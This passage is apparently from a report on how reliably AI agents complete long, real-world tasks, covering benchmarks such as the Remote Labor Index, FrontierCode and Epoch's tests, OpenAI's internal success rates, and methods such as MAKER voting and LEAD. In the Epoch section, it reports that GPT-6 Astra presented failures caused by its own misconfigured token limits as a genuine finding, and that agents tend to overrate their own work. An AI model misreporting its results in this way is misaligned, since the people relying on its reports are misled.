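But their detector measures how evenly an agent's last five tool calls are spread across different tools, not whether the agent is failing. In practice, it is triggered only when those calls involve at least four tools. It could therefore flag an agent that is working normally, such as one that searches the web, opens a page, writes a file and runs a command, and it would miss an agent stuck repeating one command. The researchers have not yet compared the detector's results with runs that people have labelled, so the 19% may only show that DeepSeek V3 uses a wider range of tools.

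The share of runs that ended before the agent completed any subtask is more direct evidence of trouble on long tasks. Between the shortest and longest tasks, this share rose from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3 and from 1% to 25% for GLM-4.5 Air.

The paper's main tables give single-attempt success and partial credit. They omit the share of tasks that a model completed in all three runs. The tables show that models fail more often on long tasks, but not whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. The company would need to know this to divide the work in advance.

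Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 80% towards the 93% it achieves on the shortest. But they overlook that every part has to succeed. If four independent parts each had a 93% chance of success, the whole task would succeed only about 74% of the time, compared with 80% in a single run. Splitting would help only if each part were easier than a typical short task, or if someone caught the faulty parts and had them redone.

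## How often agents' real work is good enough to use

Most of the success rates so far come from automatically scored tests, which don't show whether anyone would want to use the result. Several groups have therefore given agents work that clients, software projects or employers needed, and judged the results by the standards of the people who would use them.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. They come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that built the index, gives examples in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Another supplied only a recorded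 voiceover and wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent gets credit for a project only if they judge its work to be at least as good, which is a proxy for whether a paying client would accept it.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached that standard on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. According to Scale AI, the other organisation behind the index, freelancers earned $143,991 for all the projects, while Manus would have earned $1,720 for its six. That is an average of about $290 per project, less than half the $600 average for the full set.

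Results have improved quickly since then. The last three rows of this table come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Agent or model | Date of results | Projects at least as good as the freelancer's |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
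| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Some of the early rise may come from better scaffolds. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. It also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the finished files, compares them with the client's brief and sends the work back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center found that this improved the results.

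A score of 41.3% is also closer to a freelancer's level than it looks, because a second freelancer of equal skill would probably score well below 100%. If the evaluators never called a tie, that freelancer would match the standard only half the time. Ties count as successes on the index, so the real figure would be higher than 50%.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an agent. This automated judge opened both versions of a project in the right software and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched the human rate of about 3%. But it accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did,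 so an automated judge may be good enough to compare two agents but not to estimate how much of their work is usable.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why agents' work is hard to judge. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. Only someone who opens the 3D file would notice the mismatch, and current agents are not very good at operating 3D software. The critic in the scaffold needs the same skill, so it can miss the same faults.

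On these projects, each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need increased. In mid-2026, agents still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some artwork and code that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against calculating time horizons. A company that wants to hand over varied office or design work can't predict from a job's length whether an agent will manage it.

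### Code that a project would accept

The time a task takes a person predicts an agent's success better in software. In open-source projects, programmers called maintainers already judge whether work is usable when they decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project's code. METR's 2026 study of changes written by agents found that maintainers would reject many that pass the automatic tests.

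The FrontierCode benchmark tries to measure whether maintainers would merge an agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also set the merge requirements, under which a change must be correct, include good tests, follow the project's style and leave unrelated code alone. The benchmark grades each solution using tests, weighted criteria and other checks. Lu and colleagues report that this method accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier coding benchmark.

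Some of the criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse any change that fails one. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. The average score is therefore lower than the share of solutions that pass every blocking criterion, unless all of those solutions meet the other criteria too. If the passing solutions averaged 80%, an overall average of 49% would mean that about 61% of solutions passed every blocking criterion.

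Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of FrontierCode in October. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1, and its projects are 25% larger. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
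| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

Less than eight points separated the six models on version 1.1, but on version 2.0 the best scored almost twice as high as the worst. The larger changes in version 2.0 may be the reason, since longer runs also separated some models in the document-editing tests. But Cognition also made the grading stricter and added new kinds of work, such as security fixes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

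Claude Fable 5.2, released two weeks later, scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. FrontierCode is probably the closest of these tests to the billing job. If the company's programmers are as strict as these maintainers, they will often reject even the best agents' changes or send them back for more work. According to Cognition, agents mainly struggle to work out what the user wants, respect unwritten constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. An automatic comparison of old and new invoices would catch few of these faults.

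### An employer's own tasks

An employer can judge agents' work by its own standards, as open-source maintainers do. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave agents some tasks from his own job, and they failed all of them.

Epoch has since turned this into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the test's October edition in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Its staff graded the results by hand against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

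In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that Epoch would have rejected every one of these results or asked for changes if an employee had submitted them. The models may also have done less than 65% of the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones.

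The models generally did well at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a crowded chart that was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake. When it ran a small experiment on other models, it set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who didn't check the settings could easily have believed it.

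A commenter compared these faults with the first results of the Remote Labor Index, where 45.6% of the failures were work below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed files. Epoch's crowded chart resembles the first kind. A client can spot the second kind more easily, because they will notice a missing or broken file when they try to open it.

Epoch's test has only 11 tasks from a single research organisation, so the averages are weak evidence about other workplaces. The average also understates what the models can do for Epoch. Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Each time Epoch removes a task that models can do, the average falls because the remaining tasks are harder.

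Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. None of them met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI ability.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Epoch chose a few tasks in advance, but AI companies can study the thousands that their researchers give to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often these agents succeed without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the main results.

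| Human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Udinmwen (2026), in TechRadar, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve monitoring a model as it trains, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after training. A researcher who knows only the average would misjudge how far to trust agents with either kind of task.

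A model also judges which tasks count as successes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report from September, describes how an agent looks for evidence of each task's outcome, classifies the task as a success or a failure, and estimates how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. This probably excludes a lot of work that is hard to check, such as deciding which experiment to run next, and agents may do worse on such work.

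OpenAI's classifier could overrate agents' work, as the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index did. It has some advantages over that judge, because its evidence can include what happened after the agent finished and is mostly text and code rather than 3D models or video. But if it does overrate the work, the true success rates are lower than the published ones.

Many tasks succeed only because someone steps in. In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. So agents that could get help succeeded more than twice as often in that period as agents working alone. At the billing company, a programmer might intervene by answering a question about sales tax halfway through the job.

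OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if people discard its bad results quickly. Some interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

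Google has published the same kind of data for Gemini 4 Argon in its model card, the document that describes the model and its test results. The figures imply that Google's agents do slightly worse than OpenAI's, as the next part explains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research, but that people remain involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly.

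### Benchmark horizons and real-work horizons

In the essay mentioned earlier, Naam uses the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that well-known charts of AI progress greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimates an 80% horizon for each company's internal work and the horizon the same models would have on METR's tasks. His estimate for METR's tasks is 33 times the one for internal work at OpenAI, and 41 times at Google.

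A similar comparison uses the best models of any company on 1 September, whose estimated 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. With those internal horizons, the ratios of 33 and 41 correspond to six to seven hours on METR's tasks.

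Naam adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

The published success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve has two adjustable numbers, so two success rates are enough to draw it. Placing OpenAI's rates at the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

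| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's conclusion depends heavily on his choice of the 80% level. The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by his ratios, and the 80% horizon has barely grown. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a rate of about one doubling every five months. That is still fast, though slower than the 89-day doubling time METR found for models released since 2024.

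The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small errors. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only a few minutes. Both success rates are far below 80%, so the curve has to extend well beyond the data to reach 80%.

There are several objections to Naam's comparison, and they differ in how much of the gap they can explain.

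**Conversion from another index.** The horizons that Naam compares with the internal data are his estimates, not METR's measurements. He inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Models with the same overall score can differ in the software skills that METR mostly tests. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 164 in software, three points less. Its mathematics score was 170, a record. Converting its overall score would overestimate its horizon on METR's tasks.

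There are fewer direct measurements, and they are less extreme. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of just over an hour is five to seven times the internal figures. Later models are better, so the gap for current models is probably larger. At the 50% level, Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. That is about 12 times the two hours and 13 minutes in the table, though the two figures may be for different models.

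Impossible tasks could explain a large part of the gap between OpenAI's and METR's results, but not all of it. METR tries to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a program it has no permission to change, or to make an idea work that turns out to be wrong. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, leaving them out would raise its 80% horizon in October from 16 minutes to about 44. That would still be only a ninth of the six to seven hours estimated for METR's tasks.

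As models improve, researchers may give agents harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, which would exaggerate it. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so neither the rise in the success rates nor the slow growth of the 80% horizon measures improvement in the models alone. This affects Naam's claim about slow growth more than his claim that a gap exists.

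**Different definitions of success and length.** METR gives its agents complete instructions for self-contained tasks. A researcher at OpenAI may start with a vague request and add details later, and any such intervention keeps the task from counting as an unassisted success. In October, the unassisted success rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. If more than half of the successful tasks of that length still needed an intervention, the success rate including assisted tasks was over 70%, which would be close to what the benchmark estimate predicts. However, the share that needed help may well have fallen by October, and some interventions surely rescued an agent that was failing for reasons other than a vague request.

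METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times professionals who are new to the project. If OpenAI instead estimates how long its own researchers would take, its two-hour tasks might take METR's professionals considerably longer, and the real gap would be smaller.

Naam's comparison uses almost no data from Anthropic, whose models have the best results on both the Remote Labor Index and FrontierCode. He replies to this objection and criticises Anthropic for publishing less detail than OpenAI. The Rundown AI cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. "Led" here means that Claude did most of a task under supervision, so the figure can't be converted into a success rate.

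Even with perfect data, a ratio of 33 would not mean that agents are 33 times worse at real work. In *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Gregory Lewis argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not how many times better. Time horizons are measured in real units of time, but they have a similar problem here because both internal 80% horizons fall in the range where Fithian found that extra minutes add little difficulty.

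The gap is clearer when we compare success rates on tasks of the same length. According to the benchmark estimates, the models that OpenAI's researchers use should complete about 80% of six-hour tasks. In OpenAI's own records, they completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours without help. Impossible tasks, unclear requests and uncertain conversions explain some of the difference, but to explain all of it, their effects would have to be large and all in the same direction. The results from FrontierCode and Epoch also make a real gap more plausible, because in both cases the people who would use the work set the standard, and the best models often fell short of it.

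Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job an agent can reliably do at work. The evidence for the exact ratios of 33 and 41, and for the claim that progress on real work is slow, is much weaker. Unassisted success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than two and a half times as high on the Remote Labor Index as Claude Fable 5 did a few months earlier. The billing company would learn more by having an agent redo a few dozen of its past jobs, with the results graded by the programmers who have to maintain the code, than by dividing a published horizon by 33.

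## Splitting a task into tiny steps and voting on each

One way to reduce failures on long tasks is to give a model less to do at a time. In 2021, OpenAI researchers had a model summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. Prompting methods such as Least-to-Most, Self-Ask and Plan-and-Solve, which followed in 2022 and 2023, have a model break a question into sub-questions, usually within a single reply.

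MAKER, a system from November 2025, takes the idea much further by making a separate call to a model for every step and holding a vote on each answer. Its developers used it to solve a puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) presents the system as joint work between the company's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin.

### How MAKER works

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Cognizant cites an Apple study in which reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

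A simple rule solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the next move shifts the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The rule, the last move and the current position determine the next move, so a call to the model needs no other history.

For every move, MAKER goes through the same procedure:

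1. It sends the model the rule, the last move and the current position, and asks for the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, and draws another.
3. It counts identical answers as votes and keeps drawing samples until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. It accepts that answer and passes the new position to the next call.

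Each call starts with a fresh context, so earlier mistakes can't lead to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long runs. But each call also relies completely on the position it receives.

Software could repair many badly formed responses, and the developers tried this first, but they found that a strange format or unusual length often meant the model had already gone wrong. In one response, the model overlooked that disk 2 was underneath disk 1, so it found three legal moves where the rule allowed only one. It went back and forth over the contradiction until it ran out of tokens. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

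Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them still mattered because they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors had been independent, the first two samples would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the entire run. Both were wrong far more often when the software accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting. Discarding both kinds of response removed many of these shared errors.

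### The voting formula

Suppose a model gets a step right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping its right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k votes. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped sequence because it has k more right votes than wrong ones. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1.

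If a task has s steps and all of them must be right, then

success = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s).

With k = 1, MAKER accepts the first answer it gets, and the formula reduces to the p^n model from earlier. With a step accuracy of 99%, each additional vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer:

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | Success on 40 steps | Success on 1,048,575 steps | Average samples per step |
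|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 67% | practically 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99.6% | practically 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.996% | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.99% | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the chance of a flawless million-step run from 34% to 99% and adds only about a third to the cost.

The formula overestimates the chance of error by counting all wrong votes as votes for the same answer. Real wrong answers often differ from one another, so they split the vote and rarely build up a lead. Two other simplifications make the estimate too low: samples are treated as independent, and every step as equally easy.

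### Why the cost grows slowly

When the model is 99% accurate on each step, raising the required lead by one vote makes a task 99 times as long about as reliable. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total number of samples grows in proportion to s × ln(s). A 40-step task needs a lead of two votes to succeed about 99% of the time, while the million-step task needs a lead of four. The million-step task has about 26,000 times as many steps and needs about 52,000 times as many samples. The samples for each step can run in parallel, so the total time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

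Voting only works if each call does very little, because answers count as agreeing only when they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. If each call produced 100 moves, a model with 99% step accuracy would get all 100 right 37% of the time, and the run would cost about 2.7 times as much for the same reliability. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost about 23,000 times as much.

### The run of a million moves

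The developers first measured several models' error rates on a random sample of moves. Some small models that answer without lengthy reasoning were about as accurate as more advanced reasoning models, and adding disks did not make single moves noticeably harder. The developers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and estimated that it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. They calculated that a reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake and so needed only one sample per move.

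The target was at least a 95% chance of a flawless run. According to the formula, k = 3 is the smallest lead that meets this target for any error rate between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 270. MAKER therefore drew at least three samples for every move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The first three samples settled the great majority of moves.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In some samples, the model mistook the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one at the top and chose an illegal move. These samples had the same move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER counted them as two separate answers. This divided the wrong votes and made it easier for the right answer to get ahead.

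Before the run, the developers had tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. That was only weak evidence that errors were independent. If the model consistently failed on one move in 5,000, a sample of 10,000 would include none of those moves about 13% of the time, even though the full puzzle would have around 200 of them. The flawless run is better evidence, though only for this puzzle and this model.

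### The objection that people did the hard part

The developers put the rule for solving the puzzle in every prompt and decided themselves how to cut the task into steps. The puzzle doesn't need a language model, because a few lines of code can print the whole solution. Models that fail to write out the moves can write that code, as Pushkin and Abbé (2026) point out in *LEAD*.

The developers don't dispute this. They reply that success takes both insight (finding a plan) and execution (carrying it out), and that most experiments mix the two. They supplied the plan to test execution alone. Cognizant describes planning and idea generation as the next step.

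Another version of MAKER does its own splitting. Some model calls propose ways to divide a problem in two, and others vote on the proposals, the answers to the small problems and how to combine those answers. With GPT-4.1 mini, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This only partly answers the objection, since multiplication also has a well-known method. The next section covers tasks with no known method.

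Voting is also difficult in the billing job because two correct refund functions will almost never have identical text. The company could run each version on last year's refunds and count versions that give the same amounts as votes for one another, but like any other test on those refunds, the vote would miss errors that they don't trigger.

### Steps that most samples get wrong

Voting lowers accuracy on a step when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time with k = 3 and only 2% of the time with k = 10. One such step is enough to make the whole run fail, even if the other steps are easy.

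Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, a row of n red checkers faces a row of n blue ones with an empty cell between them. The checkers slide or jump until the two colours have swapped places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER's test, the models received the winning strategy and could not use tools.

The researchers first compared three ways of working on both puzzles. A model wrote out the whole solution at once, made as many moves as it could and then restarted from the new position, or made one move per call. Making one move per call generally worked best. Restarting also shortens the context but doesn't separate the steps, so the benefit of splitting doesn't come only from a shorter context. However, GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on larger puzzles, probably because it could begin at an easy position and carry on through a hard one.

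On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no single move wrong more than 8% of the time. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but on larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The hard moves differed from model to model, so a vote between different models might get some of them right.

Voting could not get a model past its own hard moves. LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose instead, often could:

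| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting (k = 3) | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
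| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers per colour but solved it 96% of the time with 16. The number of moves matters less than whether the puzzle contains a position that the model consistently misreads. An average error rate from a trial run would not reveal such a position.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Pushkin and Abbé call the underlying problem the no-recovery bottleneck. A model that writes out several moves in a row may detect that a later position makes no sense and go back to correct it. A call that makes only one move cannot detect that the position it received is wrong, so an error that wins the vote at one step stays in the solution permanently.

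LEAD first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they disagree, LEAD asks the model for the next eight moves instead of one. Some of these longer samples start from the current position and others from the position before it. LEAD discards any that contradict the moves already made, then counts each remaining sample's answer for the current move as a vote. Voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

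Success depended heavily on where the model started. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move on the 15-checker puzzle right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. In tests with o4-mini on 13 checkers, LEAD's success rate fell from 76% to 28% when the longer samples did not look beyond the current move, and to zero when they all started from the current position.

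LEAD uses many more tokens than simpler methods. For o4-mini on 13 checkers, a solution took about 460,000 tokens at one move per call, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD. On 17 checkers, GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million tokens with LEAD, 21 times as many as with ordinary voting. On some moves, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer so consistently that the first-round samples often all agreed, and LEAD didn't look ahead. The researchers raised the number of first-round samples from 17 to 70 to avoid this. They knew to do so because they had already measured the model's errors against the correct solution, which someone with a new problem could not do.

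Numbering the checkers might be a simpler remedy for this puzzle. The models usually chose the right move but then wrote down the new position incorrectly, for example by leaving one checker out of a long row of identical ones. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering them but did not test it. The idea fits the finding by Willette and colleagues that models lose their place in lists without row numbers. In practical work, a program could update the position so that the model only has to choose the move.

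### Keeping results that have passed a check

MAKER never revisits a move that has won a vote. Liu and colleagues, whose retry formula appeared earlier, studied the more general question of when a system can safely build on intermediate results.

Keeping the parts a model gets right can raise its chance of completing a job. Suppose a job has two parts, and the model gets each right half the time. Four complete attempts have a 68% chance of including one with both parts right. If a perfect check kept each part as soon as it came out right, up to four tries per part would succeed 88% of the time with no more work. Liu and colleagues asked eight reasoning models to solve two unrelated mathematics problems in one run. On average, the models solved both in 8% of single runs. Even with the largest number of runs per model, either 32 or 128, they solved only a third of the pairs.

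The danger is that the system keeps a wrong result. To guarantee that N steps all come out right with a failure probability of at most δ, the share of accepted results that are wrong has to stay below

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N).

For 99% success on the million-move puzzle, only about 1 step in 104 million can go wrong, compared with 1 in 4,000 for the billing job. The earlier formula implies that extra retries don't help meet this limit, but voting can, because requiring a larger lead makes the check stricter. When each vote is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of four votes (k = 4) lets through about one wrong result in 96 million, which is why the million-step run in the table succeeds just under 99% of the time.

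Stricter checks also reject more correct results. The cost of a step is roughly the cost of one attempt, including the check, divided by the chance that an attempt passes. Longer tasks need more checks per step. If every imperfect check must approve a result, so few results pass that the total cost grows much faster than the number of steps. Requiring only a majority to approve avoids this if the checks are good enough at telling right from wrong. The total cost of N steps then grows in proportion to N × ln(N), as it does for MAKER.

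A check that can recognise a correct answer is far more useful than a vote, because the model has to produce the correct answer only once. One small DeepSeek model got 8% of a set of three-digit additions in base 7 right on its first attempt, and solved 98% of them within 32 attempts. A vote would probably have picked a wrong answer on many of these problems, unless the wrong answers were widely scattered. On base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits, the same model got none right in 32 attempts, so neither a vote nor a check could have helped.

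The system also has to decide what to pass on with each result. The answer alone may leave out an assumption that a later step needs, while the full reasoning may contain unchecked mistakes. In the billing job, later calls would need the conversion function and a note that it returns whole cents, but not the agent's remarks on why it is correct.

These guarantees have not been tested in practice. They assume a rejected attempt doesn't affect the next one, but real agents usually read the error message before trying again. The experiments also used unrelated problems, so a wrong first answer did not make the second problem harder.

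### Letting the model do the splitting

MAKER splits a process into steps that people have defined, whereas *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets a model decide how to split a long text. The scaffold stores the text as a variable in a Python program and gives the model little more than the text's length and opening words. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it up and send the pieces to further model calls. The results stay in variables, so they don't fill the main model's context.

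The recursion depth is the number of levels of calls. At depth 0, the model can use code but can't make further calls. At depth 1, it can send pieces of text to ordinary models, and at greater depths those models can split their pieces again. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the pieces:

| Test | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
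| Questions about a large body of code | 24% | 58% | 62% | 58% |
| Questions answered from 1,000 documents | 0% | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| Counts that need almost every line of a text (OOLONG) | 44% | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| Comparisons of nearly all pairs of lines | 0.1% | 44% | 58% | 76% |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the 1,000 documents because they did not fit in its context. Code alone brought most of the improvement on the first two tests. Further calls mattered more on the last two, where a keyword search is not enough and the model has to interpret almost every line.

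Qwen3-Coder, a weaker main model, scored 36% on OOLONG by itself. Its score rose to 48% at depth 1 but fell to 26% at depth 2. It often made mistakes in its code, and at depth 2 the models it called could make the same mistakes.

Where a task is split also matters. On a test of problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 scored 39% alone and 51% as a recursive model. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, it scored 66%. On the mathematics problems, splitting without hints lowered its score from 26% to 6%, while splitting with hints raised it to 32%. This supports the objection to MAKER, because some of the benefit of splitting comes from people who already know where to split.

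*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that deep recursion lets a model with a limited context solve problems that would otherwise need an exponentially larger context, while recursion with a fixed number of levels does no better than summarising the context. The proof covers only what such a system could compute in theory, however, and real models make errors at every level.

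In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated two of the tests by Zhang and colleagues with other models and got much less favourable results. Without splitting, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 each found a phrase hidden in a long text 100% of the time, but at depth 1 they found it 85% and 90% of the time. DeepSeek fell to 70% at depth 2, and its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to almost six minutes. On a question about the "magic numbers" in the text, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

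Each of Wang's results comes from a single run of 20 questions, so a difference of 15 percentage points is only three questions. DeepSeek's improvement on OOLONG, from 0% to 42%, is also misleading. Without splitting the task, the model had found the answers but written them in the wrong format, so the scoring program marked them all wrong.

### When splitting costs more than it gains

Kimi K2 scored 87% on OOLONG without splitting but only 60% with splitting at depth 1. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a simple model of when splitting helps and when it hurts. An agent loses some accuracy as its context fills up. Handing work to a fresh agent avoids this loss but can introduce errors, for example when the handover leaves out something important. If the avoidable loss eventually exceeds the loss from the handover, splitting helps on every sufficiently long task, but not on short ones.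 Otherwise, it never helps. A model that stays accurate on long texts, as Kimi K2 apparently does on OOLONG, therefore has little to gain from splitting.

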